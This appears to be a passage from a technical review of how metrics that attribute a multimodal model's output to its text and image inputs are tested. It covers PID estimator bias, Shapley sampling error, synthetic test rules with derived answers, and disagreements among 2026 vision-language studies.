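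The bias grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition*, proposed the first correction for it. A known formula gives the bias of the joint information, but not how that bias divides among the four parts. They therefore assumed that the union information, which is everything except the synergy, is too high by the same percentage as the joint information, and they call the method heuristic. They tested it on ten-dimensional variables with known answers, drawing 100 samples for each set-up, and the corrected estimates came close to the truth even for small samples.

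Lorenz and colleagues found that the correction can leave an error of 30 to 40 percent of the true joint information. The union information depends only on each input's separate relation to the output, so it is much less biased than the joint information. The correction therefore subtracts too much from the union information, which makes redundancy and synergy too high and unique information too low. This criticism is convincing because it explains the direction of the error, and the simulations cover many sample sizes and dimensions. Shuffling worked much better, as did drawing new samples from the fitted Gaussian distribution and measuring the error in their estimates. Both methods need more than 12 samples per dimension when the inputs and the output have the same number of dimensions.

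In *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions*, Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) tried to relax the Gaussian assumption. Their estimator, Flow-PID, uses neural networks to transform each variable into one that is closer to Gaussian. The transformations are reversible, so they leave the true information unchanged. To test Flow-PID, they distorted Gaussian data with reversible functions, so they could calculate the true values from the original data. The table compares Flow-PID with the estimator of Venkatesh and colleagues. The last column, calculated from the paper's values, is X1's share of the unique information.

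| Dimensions of X1, X2, Y | True U1, U2 | Gaussian estimator | Flow-PID | X1's share: true, Gaussian, Flow-PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 1.46, 0.58 | 0.29, 0.76 | 0.91, 0.50 | 72%, 28%, 65% |
| 10, 5, 2 | 0.54, 0.26 | 0, 1.19 | 0.32, 0.19 | 68%, 0%, 63% |
| 30, 10, 2 | 2.18, 0 | 0, 0.88 | 1.13, 0 | 100%, 0%, 100% |
| 100, 60, 2 | 1.01, 0 | 0, 1.97 | 0.36, 0 | 100%, 0%, 100% |

The Gaussian estimator used a million samples, so its errors come almost entirely from the false assumption. It identified the wrong input as dominant every time. Flow-PID's raw scores are too low, in one case by almost two thirds, but reporting only its shares would have hidden this because they are close to the true values.

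### Percentages of almost nothing

Dividing each score by the sum of both removes information about their absolute size. Scores of 0.001 and 0.003 nats become 25 and 75 percent, just as scores of 1 and 3 nats do. If another sample gives 0.003 and 0.001 nats, the percentages swap, although each score has changed by only 0.002 nats, a small fraction of the bias calculated above.

Suppose neither input is related to the output, and a developer converts the two estimates of mutual information into shares. With two bins per variable, one input's share falls outside 25 to 75 percent in two runs out of three, though it averages 50 percent over many runs. With ten bins, the share stays close to 50 percent (standard deviation 5.5 percentage points) because both scores are bias of nearly the same size. Under the cube-root rule, a million samples would reduce the standard deviation to 0.5 points. Every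 run would then give almost exactly 50/50, which could be mistaken for a precise measurement of a model that uses both inputs equally.

The same effect may explain the 50 percent reported for the sum and the product in the five-rule test, where the exact share is 0/0. Correcting the bias leaves both scores scattered around zero, so the percentages are still meaningless, but they can now be negative or above 100 percent, which makes it obvious that there is nothing to divide.

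Developers should therefore report the raw scores beside the shares. Amit and colleagues do this for five questions answered by PaliGemma2, another vision-language model. For one question, the table lists 0.2772 for the text's unique information, 0.857 for the image's and a text share of 56.73 percent. By the metric's definition, the share should be 24 percent. The listed share instead equals R/(R + U1), as do the shares for two other questions. The columns may be mislabeled, but nobody could have noticed the mismatch from the shares alone.

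The developer also needs a noise floor for the raw score, which can be found by running the whole procedure, including the clustering, perhaps 100 times with the outputs reshuffled each time. A score that doesn't clearly exceed the shuffled scores is not evidence of a contribution. When X2 dominates, shuffling only X1 is a better way to check X1, because it preserves the relation between X2 and the output. SmolVLM's unique information would probably pass such a test, since it is 0.57 to 0.85 bits for text and 0.48 to 0.7 bits for images, while the bias for one input with 1,000 samples and ten bins is 0.06 bits.

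Developers should report how much the scores vary over repeated samples. Amit and colleagues report a text share of 55.10 percent for PaliGemma2 on ordinary image captions and 54.80 percent on captions with a deliberate mistake. They read the small difference as stability, but without a measure of spread we don't know what size of change the metric could have detected. Repeated sampling measures only the variation, and averaging doesn't remove the bias because it is the same in every sample.

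### Sampling error in Shapley values

With two inputs, the Shapley formula uses four values of v(S), the expected output when only the inputs in S are present. But v({1}) is an average over random values of the absent X2, and developers usually estimate it from a limited number of draws. For the rule X1 + 10·X2, an estimate of v({1}) from ten draws has a standard error of 3.2, four times X1's mean absolute contribution of 0.8.

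If the developer uses new draws for each of v({1}), v({2}) and v(∅), some of X2's variation ends up in X1's score. Taking absolute values then makes this noise look like influence. X1's share of the mean absolute Shapley values should be 9.1 percent, but it is 19 percent with 10 draws, 10.9 percent with 100 and 9.3 percent with 1,000. Using the same draws for all three values cancels the noise, and X1's share is then 9.1 percent even with 10 draws.

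With many inputs, developers also have to sample the orders in which inputs are added. The sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders sampled, so halving it takes four times as many. This is one reason Amit and colleagues object to the "high Monte Carlo cost" of MultiSHAP, which scores interactions between image patches and words.

### Sign, order, proportion and magnitude

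The two estimators of Liang and colleagues returned the exact values on AND, OR and XOR. These rules have only four input combinations, so the estimators need no clustering and have almost no sampling error. Passing these tests therefore mainly shows that the optimisation works.

A harder test by the same researchers starts from three random vectors of 50 numbers each. One is private to X1, one is private to X2, and both inputs share the third. Fixed transformations generate each high-dimensional input from its private vector and the shared vector. The label depends on a chosen subset of the three vectors. If it depends only on the shared one, for example, all the information should be redundant.

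One estimator, CVX, clusters the data and then solves the optimisation problem exactly. The other, BATCH, uses neural networks instead of clusters. Amit and colleagues built their metric on the CVX approach, and Zhao and colleagues later ran Flow-PID on the same design. The table gives redundancy (R) and synergy (S) in bits and omits the unique parts, none of which exceeds 0.02 bits.

| The label depends on | Answer key | CVX | BATCH | Flow-PID |
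|---|---|---|---|---|
| the shared vector | R 0.58, S 0 | R 0.16, S 0.05 | R 0.29, S 0 | R 0.51, S 0 |
| both private vectors | R 0, S 0.56 | R 0.07, S 0.14 | R 0.11, S 0.15 | R 0.12, S 0.30 |
| both private vectors and half of the shared one | R 0.18, S 0.36 | R 0.07, S 0.12 | R 0.11, S 0.10 | R 0.20, S 0.23 |

In the first row, all three estimators identify the right type of information, but CVX's estimate is barely a quarter of the amount in the key and BATCH's is half. The amount in the key is itself uncertain, because the construction determines only the type of information. Liang and colleagues inferred the amount from the accuracy of the best models on these datasets, converting accuracies of 67 to 75 percent into 0.42 to 0.59 bits. If the label has two equally common classes and no model could beat 75 percent, the information must lie between 0.19 and 0.5 bits, so 0.58 would be too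 high. A better model might exist, which would allow a higher value. Still, CVX and BATCH differ by almost a factor of two, so at least one of them has the wrong magnitude.

The target quantity in the second row may be wrong. The key lists a label based on both private vectors as pure synergy, yet all three estimators find some redundancy. Zhao and colleagues say that BATCH overestimates redundancy, but their own estimate is just as high. Unless the label works like XOR, each input is somewhat informative by itself. The definition that all three estimators use can count this as redundancy, as it does for AND, so the estimates may be more accurate than the key.

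In the third row, BATCH has the order wrong, with slightly more redundancy than synergy. CVX has the lowest total, but its proportions are the best. Redundancy makes up 37 percent of its total, compared with 33 percent in the key and 47 percent for Flow-PID. So an estimator can pass on proportion while it fails on magnitude, and developers need to decide which kind of agreement their use requires:

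| Level of agreement | What has to be right | A use that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | whether a score is positive, negative or zero | finding out whether a model ignores the picture |
| Order | which score is larger | deciding which input to examine first |
| Proportion | the ratio between scores | reporting that text contributes 55 percent |
| Magnitude | the scores themselves | comparing the amount of information in two datasets |

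Choosing a model for a new dataset seems to require only proportions. Liang and colleagues matched a new dataset to the synthetic dataset with the closest proportions of the four parts, then recommended the three models that had done best on that synthetic dataset. On six real datasets, the recommended models reached 95 to 100 percent of the best model's accuracy, even though BATCH's magnitudes may be far too low. Flow-PID came closer to the key's magnitudes, but when Zhao and colleagues compared it with BATCH on five real datasets, it did better on one, worse on one and about equally well on three.

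Amit and colleagues report text shares such as 55.45 percent, which are accurate only if the metric gets the proportions right. But for the two weighted sums, Shekhar's "High" and "Low" labels can be used to check only whether the metric puts the contributions in the right order.

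## Choosing rules that a wrong metric fails

A developer can find out which errors a set of rules can detect by inventing obviously wrong metrics and working out on paper how each would score. Programmers check software tests the same way, by inserting deliberate bugs and counting how many the tests detect.

### Four wrong metrics on the five published rules

The constant metric returns 50/50 for any data. The squared-correlation metric squares each input's correlation with the output and divides by the sum of the two squares, so it detects only straight-line relationships. The winner metric assigns 100 percent to whichever input scores higher. The sorting metric computes correct shares (of mean absolute Shapley values, in this example), but a bug always assigns the smaller share to X1.

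The table shows the share each would give X1 in the test by Amit and colleagues, judged by Shekhar's expected values.

| Fusion rule | Expected | Constant | Squared correlation | Winner | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 + X2 | about 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 or 100% (fails) | 50% |
| X1·X2 | about 50% | 50% | random (usually fails) | 0 or 100% (fails) | 50% |
| X1 + 10·X2 | "Low" | 50% (fails) | 0.99% | 0% | 9.1% |
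| X1 + 100·X2 | "Very low" | 50% (fails) | 0.01% | 0% | 0.99% |
| X2 | about 0% | 50% (fails) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The constant metric passes both the sum and the product. It fails each of the last three rules, but the other three metrics pass all of them, so any one of those rules would have been enough to catch it.

Squared correlation fails only on the product, where both correlations are zero and the share is a ratio of two sampling errors. Even there, the share falls between 25 and 75 percent in about one run in three. If the developer averages the share over 100 runs, the result is usually within 4 points of 50 percent, and the metric passes all five rules. Averaging also lets the winner metric pass, because it picks each input about half the time when neither is stronger.

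The sorting metric passes on all five rules because X1 is never the stronger input. On a real model with the text as X1, it would always rank the text as the weaker modality.

The winner metric is the most awkward case because it returns X1's correct share for every rule where that share is defined. Under the definition of unique information that Amit and colleagues adopted, the share is 0 percent for each of the last three rules and undefined for the other two.

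### A constant metric in practice

A real network has produced something very close to the constant metric. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Montgomery and Tavakkoli (2026), in *BioSync*, describe a small transformer that combines four modalities from wearable sensors and speech recordings into a single health score. The modalities are heart rate variability, brain activity (EEG), wrist movement and speech. The network computes attention weights, which determine how strongly it draws on each modality at one step of the calculation. These weights add up to one, which makes them look like contribution shares.

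In one synthetic scenario with 360 simulated people, speech was a null modality. Its features were pure noise, while the other three modalities contained features that depended on each person's hidden severity of illness. The researchers measured each modality's contribution by setting its features to their training average and recording how far the AUC fell. (AUC measures how well the score separates ill from healthy people, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.) The figures are averages over eight simulated datasets.

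| | Heart rate variability | EEG | Movement | Speech (noise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Fall in AUC after removal | 0.037 | 0.026 | 0.027 | −0.002 |

Removing modalities identified the useless one, but attention weights failed to. The average attention weights stayed between 0.249 and 0.251 across seven scenarios. In a scenario where all four modalities were equally useful, a developer could have thought those weights were correct.

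Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues attribute the uniform weights largely to how training went at this model and sample size. Other training settings made attention vary more from person to person, but the AUC did not improve. The network also has a linear path from the features to the score that bypasses attention, so a modality can strongly affect the score without receiving any attention.

Removal is better, though still imprecise. Across the same seven scenarios, the rank correlation between removal effects and the modalities' true signal strength averaged only 0.37. The correlation was 0.85 in the scenario with the null modality.

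Another scenario checks removal itself. The class depended on the sign of a product of two hidden variables, one behind the heart data and one behind the EEG. Removing either modality lowered BioSync's AUC by about 0.07 but barely changed that of a logistic regression, because a linear model cannot use a product. Both results are plausible for their respective models, although the data were the same.

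### Ten rules with derived answers

The target quantity for every rule below is the Shapley effect. The inputs are independent standard normal variables except where noted in the table. N is unobserved noise with variance 1, and B is an input that equals +1 or −1 with equal probability.

| Rule | X1's correct share | Wrong answer to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. X1 + b·X2, with b = 0.5, 1 and 2 | 80%, 50%, 20% | 67%, 50%, 33% from a metric of weights; 100% or 0% from the winner metric |
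| 2. X2 + N | 0% | about 10% from mutual information with ten bins, 1,000 samples and no bias correction |
| 3. X1 + 2·X2, with the inputs handed over in reverse order | 20% | 80% from the sorting metric |
| 4. X1 + X2, with X2 recorded in units a thousand times smaller | 50% | 99.9% from the raw gradient |
| 5. X1·X2, with means 1 and 3 | 86.4% | 50% from a baseline of zero; 90% from squared correlation |
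| 6. X1²·X2 | 33.3% | 67% from integrated gradients; 50% from Shapley values with a baseline of zero |
| 7. X1 XOR X2, with an unused third bit | 50% (X2 50%, X3 0%) | noise from any metric that examines inputs one at a time |
| 8. B·X1 + X2 | 25% (B 25%, X2 50%) | 0% from squared correlation or from averaging signed gradients |
| 9. X2, with a correlation of 0.9 between the inputs | 40.5% with conditional replacement, 0% with independent replacement | the share that belongs to the other kind of replacement |
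| 10. G-function of three inputs | 77.4% (X2 21.7%, X3 0.9%) | 33% each from the constant metric; noise from squared correlation |

The weights in rule 1 pass through 1 to distinguish a metric of unique information, which would jump from 100 to 0 percent at that point, from a metric of variance, which would change smoothly. A test at only b = 10 and b = 100 can't tell a jump from a steep slope.

Rule 6 separates more quantities than any other rule in the table. The variance of X1²·X2 is E[X1⁴]·E[X2²] = 3. Knowing X1 alone leaves the expected output at zero, so X1 explains none of the variance by itself. Knowing X2 alone makes the expected output X2, which has a variance of 1. The remaining 2 is interaction, split equally between the inputs, so X1 gets 1/3 of the total and X2 gets 2/3. X1 gets less despite its higher exponent because X1² is never negative, so only X2 determines the sign of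 the output. A first-order index gives X1 0 percent, and normalised total indices give it 40 percent. Including the two wrong answers in the table, there are five different shares for X1.

In rule 8, raising X1 raises the output in half of all cases and lowers it in the other half. X1 therefore seems to have no effect on average, although B·X1 accounts for half of the variance. Neither B nor X1 alone changes the expected output, so each is credited with a quarter of the variance.

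The G-function in rule 10 is a standard test function in sensitivity analysis. Each input is uniform between 0 and 1, and the output is a product with one factor per input:

gᵢ = (|4Xᵢ − 2| + aᵢ)/(1 + aᵢ)

The constant aᵢ sets the input's importance, which is high when aᵢ is 0 and slight when it is 9. Every factor has a mean of 1 and a variance of vᵢ = 1/(3·(1 + aᵢ)²). The variance of each interaction is the product of the variances involved, as the formulas in *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels* (2019) imply. For constants of 0, 1 and 9, the variances are 1/3, 1/12 and 1/300, and the total is

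(1 + 1/3)·(1 + 1/12)·(1 + 1/300) − 1 = 0.449

Splitting each interaction equally among its inputs gives the shares in the table. No input is linearly correlated with the output, because |4X − 2| is symmetric around ½.

Some of these rules expose a wrong metric only when the tolerance is tight. In rule 5, squared correlation returns 90 percent where the correct answer is 86.4, so a developer who accepts errors of 5 points will pass the metric. Squared correlation still fails on rules 6, 7, 8 and 10, which is why the set needs several rules for the same kind of error.

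The rules should also cover different classes of test function. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022) adopts a taxonomy with three classes: functions with few important inputs and weak interactions, functions where all inputs matter but interactions are weak, and functions with substantial interactions among all important inputs. The last class is the hardest for estimators. Three of the five published rules belong to the easiest class, and only the product belongs to the hardest.

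### The same exercise for unique information

A metric of unique information needs its own answer key, because the ten answers don't apply to it. Independent bits make the key easy to build, since the unique parts of independent components add up. In this test, X1 has one private bit, X2 has three, and both contain the same two shared bits. Each input also has one extra bit. Y lists the four private bits, the two shared bits and the XOR of the two extra bits.

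The correct parts are 1 bit unique to X1, 3 bits unique to X2, 2 redundant bits and 1 synergistic bit. X1's share of the unique information is therefore 1/(1 + 3), or 25 percent. A metric based on each input's mutual information would return 3/(3 + 5), or 37.5 percent, because it counts the redundant bits for both inputs. A Shapley split of the information would return 2.5/7, or 35.7 percent, and the winner metric would return zero.

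The eight bits have 256 equally likely combinations. A developer can list each once and give the metric the exact distribution, which removes sampling error. By changing the numbers of private bits, they can produce any fraction, including a 50 percent that doesn't come from 0/0.

### When the answer key resembles the metric

A good set of rules doesn't help if the answer key favours one of the methods being tested. The benchmark in *AGOP-IxG* may have this problem. Its key for the two nonlinear tasks is gradient times input, and its author, Raj Katakam, describes his own method, AGOP-IxG, as exactly gradient times input, applied to a filtered gradient.

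The filter works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g of the predicted class's score for every training case.
2. Average the products g·gᵀ over all cases. This gives a matrix M, whose main directions are those in which the score changes most across the training data.
3. Drop every direction whose strength (eigenvalue) is below 1 percent of the strongest one.
4. For a new case, multiply its gradient by the reduced matrix, and then by the input's distance from the training mean.

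The key can put other methods at a disadvantage. For example, one class score in the interaction task is x0·x1 + x2. The key uses gradient times input, which gives 2, 2 and 1.5 at (2, 1, 1.5) because it counts the joint effect once for each factor. With a baseline at the mean, which is zero, the Shapley value gives 1, 1 and 1.5. The key therefore ranks x2 last, while an exact Shapley method ranks it first and loses points. Integrated gradients gives the same values as the Shapley method for this formula and loses the same points.

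Each table cell gives the rank correlation with the key, followed by the share of attribution that went to inputs the rule doesn't use.

| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 / 6.6% | 0.52 / 24.4% | 0.53 / 40.2% |
| SHAP | 0.64 / 16.0% | 0.51 / 40.9% | 0.47 / 49.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 / 24.5% | 0.40 / 45.3% | 0.43 / 52.6% |
| Gradient times input | 0.52 / 29.9% | 0.40 / 46.1% | 0.43 / 53.6% |
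| LIME | 0.70 / 17.2% | 0.36 / 61.9% | 0.23 / 62.9% |

AGOP-IxG has the highest correlation in all three tasks, but plain gradient times input, which has the same formula as the key, trails SHAP in each of them. Similarity to the key's definition therefore doesn't explain the ranking by itself. The methods explain a trained network, whose gradients evidently differ a lot from those of the rule the key describes.

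A better explanation is that the filter removes attribution to inputs the rule ignores. This may not be an improvement, because the network might use those inputs. In the two nonlinear tasks, the training labels contained random noise, and the network classified every training case correctly but only 84 to 85 percent of the test cases. To fit every noisy label, it must have memorised some of them, quite possibly with the help of the inputs the rule ignores. If so, hiding those inputs makes the scores match the rule better but describe the network less accurately.

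Katakam defends the benchmark as "intentionally method-agnostic", meaning that it can score any method that returns one number per input. This doesn't answer the objection to the key, because it concerns only the format of the scores. He doesn't list the choice of key among the limitations either. He also ran a test without a key on two real datasets, removing the top-ranked inputs and retraining the model. AGOP-IxG came last of five on one dataset and third on the other. The differences were small, and he argues that this test measures overall rankings, which he did not design the method for.

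Running all five methods on the true function instead of the network would show how much the scores depend on the choice of answer key. Gradient times input would score a perfect 1 by construction, and any shortfall in SHAP's score would come from its different definition of contribution, apart from sampling error. Another option is to publish a second ranking with Shapley values as the key, since leading both rankings would be much stronger evidence that a method is accurate.

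Some overlap between metric and key is unavoidable and harmless. A developer testing an estimator of Shapley values has to compare its output with Shapley values. The overlap becomes a problem when the comparison is used to decide which kind of method is better.

### Drawing rules at random

Developers also choose their rules knowing how their own metric works, and may unintentionally favour cases it handles well. Sensitivity analysts have the same problem with their standard functions. *Derivative based global sensitivity analysis and its entropic link* (2023) shows how much the choice can matter, because bounds on an entropy-based measure were tight for monotonic functions but could be loose for others. The paper therefore also tests them on 1,000 random functions of three inputs.

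Becker (2020) introduced this approach, calling it a "metafunction". A metafunction randomly combines simple functions into new test problems, tuned to resemble real models in their kinds of response and in how many inputs matter. He used it to compare ten methods for finding the important inputs, on functions with up to 100 inputs and with up to 1,000 model runs. On average, methods that sample the model directly did better than those that first fit a faster substitute for it. The substitutes became competitive at around 10 to 20 runs per input, so a comparison at a single number of runs could have favoured either group.

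*A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) extended the recipe to compare eight estimators of the total index. Each test function has between 3 and 100 inputs, and every input gets one of ten shapes at random, such as a cubic, a step, a sine wave or no effect at all. The recipe adds products for 30 to 50 percent of all pairs of inputs and 10 to 30 percent of all triples. It draws the weights so that most are small and a few are large, because in real models a few inputs usually account for most of the variance. The input distribution, the number of runs, the sampling method and the measure of success also vary at random, across 18,432 settings.

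Four estimators had a median correlation of about 0.9 with the reference ranking of the inputs, three had about 0.35 and one had about 0.2. But almost all of them ranked the inputs reasonably well when there were ten or fewer, so a comparison on the three-input Ishigami function alone would probably have missed most of the difference.

The way the estimators work explains part of the gap. Jansen's, one of the best, redraws a single input, records how much the output changes, and divides half the average squared change by the output variance. Under X1 + 10·X2, redrawing X1 changes the output by the difference between two standard normal values, whose average square is 2. Half of that is 1 and the output variance is 101, so the index is 1/101, the correct 0.99 percent. Jansen's estimate can't be negative because it averages squares. Several of the weaker estimators subtract one large average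 from another, so sampling error can push an index below 0 or above 1 and reverse the ranking.

An estimator's success also depended on the performance measure. Razavi and Gupta's estimator was among the best at ranking inputs, but in some settings its average error exceeded 100, even though the index can't be larger than 1. Puy and colleagues attribute this to a bias that raises all inputs' indices together, which preserves their order. The choice between two ranking measures alone accounted for 20 to 30 percent of the variation in the estimators' ranking scores. The proportion of interactions made no difference to any estimator.

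Random functions usually lack exact reference values. Puy and colleagues estimated theirs with a larger sample and Jansen's estimator, which was also one of the eight estimators being compared. This is less serious than the overlap in AGOP-IxG because all eight estimate the same quantity, but errors in the reference values could still favour Jansen's slightly. The risk is greater when the reference sample is small. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) reports a test on 500 random functions of ten inputs. Its reference values came from a Monte Carlo sample of 2,000, the same number of observations that the new estimator received, so some of the measured error may come from the reference values.

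Developers can avoid this by building the random functions from parts with known variances, an option that Puy and colleagues mention but leave for future work. For independent inputs, subtract from each simple function its mean and divide by its standard deviation, so that it has mean 0 and variance 1. All the terms are then uncorrelated, and each contributes the square of its weight to the variance. For example, take

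Y = 2·h1(X1) + h2(X2) + 3·h1(X1)·h2(X2)

where h1 and h2 are any two functions prepared in this way. The three terms contribute 4, 1 and 9. Half of the 9 goes to each input, so X1's Shapley effect is 8.5/14, or 60.7 percent, whatever the shapes of h1 and h2. A program can generate thousands of such rules with exact answers, for any number of inputs.

A failure on a random rule with fifty terms doesn't show what caused it, though. To find the cause, the developer can delete terms one by one until the error disappears, or look for a rule among the ten above that produces the same error.

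## What a pass says about real models

A metric that passes ten well-chosen rules and a thousand random ones is correct on those rules. To conclude that its 55 percent for a real model is also correct, a developer needs four further premises:

1. The score measures the same quantity on the model as in the test, and this is the quantity people want to know.
2. The model's inputs are distributed enough like the test inputs.
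3. The model combines its inputs in ways that the rules cover.
4. The estimation error is no larger on the real data.

The test cannot establish any of these, because each one compares the test with something outside it.

The first premise is doubtful in the running example. In the five-rule test, Y is a single number and the whole output. In a vision-language model, Y is an embedding, and much of what it contains may never affect the answer. A text share of 55 percent therefore describes the unique information in the embedding, and interpreting it as influence on the answer requires a further assumption.

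Shekhar raises the second premise, conceding that real embeddings may be anisotropic (much more spread out in some directions than in others), low-rank (confined to a few directions) or clustered. Suppose K-means sorts an embedding into ten clusters, and the embedding has a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. The clusters will divide it almost entirely along the first direction, so any information in the second is lost. If the model uses the second direction to answer, the input's score will be too low. The preprint's single Gaussian variables have only one direction, so testing on them can't reveal this error.

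On the third premise, Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022) argue in *GraphFramEx* that evaluations of explanation methods for graph neural networks, which process items connected by links, often use a few synthetic datasets that are too simple to support broad conclusions. The fourth premise is unlikely to hold without a check, because sampling bias grows with the number of bins and dimensions.

### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

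As an invented example, suppose that 95 percent of sound metrics and 60 percent of faulty ones pass a set of rules. A pass then multiplies the odds that a metric is sound by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. A failure divides them by 0.40/0.05, or 8. Harder rules make a pass more informative. If only 5 percent of faulty metrics passed, a pass would multiply the odds by 19. But some faults appear only on real embeddings, and metrics with those faults will pass however hard the rules are.

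Shekhar similarly calls a pass necessary but not sufficient for trusting the metric on real data. However, a pass is necessary only if the answer key is right. A perfect estimator of unique information would give X1 exactly 0 percent under X1 + 10·X2, and Shekhar would count this against the estimator. A failure is strong evidence against a metric only when the key lists the quantity the metric is meant to measure.

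### Dummy text on a real model

The metric gave the unused input zero under the rule Y = X2. Amit and colleagues ran a similar test on a real model, replacing the text with Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless Latin filler text. They report average shares without a measure of spread, and don't name the model or dataset. The last column shows a change in the direction that Shekhar, in *VLMs Are Mostly Reading, Not Looking*, treats as right for such checks.

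| Input | Text's share | Expected change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.4% | |
| Dummy text | 52.3% | down |
| Noise added to the image | 55.1% | up |
| Words in random order | 61.2% | not stated |

The dummy text lowered the text's share by only 5.1 points, and the noisy image moved the share in the wrong direction. (Amit and colleagues write that dummy text increases text reliance, but their table shows a decrease.)

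The 52.3 percent doesn't prove that the metric is wrong, because there are at least four possible explanations:

- Meaningless text can still shape the output. If each case gets a different passage, the words and their number vary, and the output embedding may vary with them. The metric would then be right to find unique information in the text.
- The text embedding may contain information from the picture. In models that place the image before the text in one sequence, the text positions can draw on the image from the first layer onwards. An embedding taken from a later layer is no longer text alone.
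- Both scores may have fallen. Without a question, the model has less reason to use the picture in any particular way. If the unique information fell from 0.574 to 0.0523 bits for the text and from 0.426 to 0.0477 bits for the image, the shares would match the reported ones, although about nine tenths of the information had gone.
- Sampling error pulls shares toward 50 percent when both true scores are small.

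Giving every case the same dummy sentence would help separate some of these possibilities. The text embedding at the input would then be constant and carry no information, so the text's correct share there would be 0 percent. This would be the real-model equivalent of Y = X2. A share of 52 percent at the input would show an error in the computation, while a share that rose only in later layers would suggest that picture information had entered the text embedding. The raw scores would show whether the text and picture scores had both fallen.

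The other checks on real data are weak because they make no prediction that a result could contradict. Amit and colleagues attribute the larger image share under noise to the model adapting to the altered input. When a wrong word in the caption hardly changes the shares, they interpret this as stability. Shekhar interprets nearly the same numbers as evidence that the models fail to use the image.

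Shekhar's *Fusion Architecture Determines What a VLM Pays Attention To* makes one prediction about published models, and the results contradict it. In an experiment that changed only how a model combines text and image, text had a share of 61.5 percent when it selected from the image and 54.4 percent when both were placed in one sequence. BLIP is the only one of the six published models that uses the first design, so it should have a higher text share than the others. On GQA, a set of questions about images, it has the lowest, at 54.58 percent against 61.44 to 81.39 percent for the others. Shekhar cites the 17-point gap between BLIP and LLaVA-1.5 as agreement with the experiment, but the gap runs in the opposite direction.

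Even the size of that gap is uncertain. LLaVA-1.5's text share on GQA is 71.73 percent in Shekhar's post and 57.90 percent in the preprint. The preprint's figure would make the gap 3.3 points. For the four model families in both tables, the post's text shares on CLEVR are identical to the preprint's on NLVR2, so at least one column is probably mislabeled.

### Do the 2026 studies disagree about synergy?

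The conference version by Amit and colleagues attributes the imbalance between text and image to "low cross-modal synergy". *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) and *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also apply PID to vision-language models and find high synergy on some tasks, though the studies measured different things.

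| | Amit and colleagues | Xiu and colleagues | Fang and colleagues, text and image | Fang and colleagues, video and audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | output embedding | probabilities of the answer options | probabilities of the answer options | probabilities of the answer options, given the question |
| Estimator | clusters, then optimisation | BATCH (neural networks) | BATCH | BATCH |
| Models | 6 | 26 | 20 | 3 |
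| Benchmarks | VQAv2, GQA, CLEVR, ScienceQA, FOIL-COCO | MMBench, POPE, Reefknot, PMC-VQA | the same four, MMStar, MMMU | MUSIC-AVQA |
| Synergy | near zero, according to Shekhar | high on MMBench and POPE, lower on the other two | broadly the same pattern | low |

The choice of which output to measure matters most. Suppose a model's output embedding contains ten bits from the text, ten bits from the picture and one bit that is the XOR of two further bits, one from the text and one from the picture. All the bits are independent, and the model answers from the XOR bit alone. Synergy is then 1 of the 21 bits in the embedding, or about 5 percent, but it is all of the information in the answer. A study that measured the embedding would correctly report almost no synergy, while a study that measured the answer would correctly report only synergy.

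The answer format also favours synergy. Suppose the picture shows a red or a blue car, and the text lists the two colours as options A and B in random order. The correct letter is an XOR of the colour and the order, so neither the picture nor the text helps on its own. Any model that answers such questions correctly will show high synergy. This may be why Xiu and colleagues find little unique visual information on any benchmark.

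Xiu and colleagues' way of removing an input could have the same effect. They replace the whole text with random noise, which also removes the question and the options. If the model then gives the valid options too little total probability, the procedure replaces its prediction with equal probabilities for each. The picture alone seems to provide no information, so more of the total counts as synergy. They acknowledge that this probe is approximate. In their video and audio analysis, Fang and colleagues made the switch to equal probabilities gradual, because a sudden switch can create differences unrelated to the evidence.

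The format can't explain everything, though. After ordinary fine-tuning, Fang and colleagues measured a synergy of 1.20 on MMStar for Qwen2.5-VL-7B but only 0.20 for Gemma3-12B. The models' accuracies were much closer, at 62.0 and 56.2 percent. Either Gemma relies far more on the text, or the noise affects the two models differently.

Xiu and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't use PID, in which they removed the image and measured the loss in accuracy. Models with higher synergy scores lost more, with rank correlations of 0.81 on MMBench and 0.74 on POPE, but only 0.46 on Reefknot and 0.40 on PMC-VQA. This is good evidence that the score tracks use of the image, but it doesn't show that the score separates synergy from unique visual information, because a model that relied on either would lose accuracy without the image.

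The agreement between Xiu and colleagues and Fang and colleagues is weaker support than it appears. Fang and colleagues describe their text-image analysis as "reference validation" of the earlier study. It uses the same estimator and four of the same benchmarks, so an error in BATCH would affect both.

Shekhar's evidence for near-zero synergy includes a chart in which synergy barely changes from one layer to the next, but a constant synergy of 0.4 bits would look just as flat as a constant zero. The preprint's estimates for SmolVLM put synergy at 12 to 29 percent of the total information, depending on how values from the ranges of the four parts are matched, although some of this may be sampling bias. Shekhar also cites low ratios of synergy to total information, which are more relevant evidence.

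The synergy that Fang and colleagues measure depends heavily on the choice of inputs. In the same paper, with the same estimator, they find high synergy between a question and a picture but low synergy between a video and its sound. For the video and sound, they hold the question fixed and measure what each input adds. On questions that should require both, synergy was only 0.21 to 0.32, compared with 1.25 to 1.42 for the unique information in the video. Removing the sound lowered Qwen2.5-Omni 7B's accuracy by only 4 points.

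These studies don't yet establish a disagreement because they share no benchmark, though LLaVA-1.5 appears in both the conference paper and the study by Xiu and colleagues. Running both estimators on LLaVA-1.5 with the same questions, once for the embedding and once for the answer, would show whether there is a disagreement.

### Estimators that pass on Gaussian data

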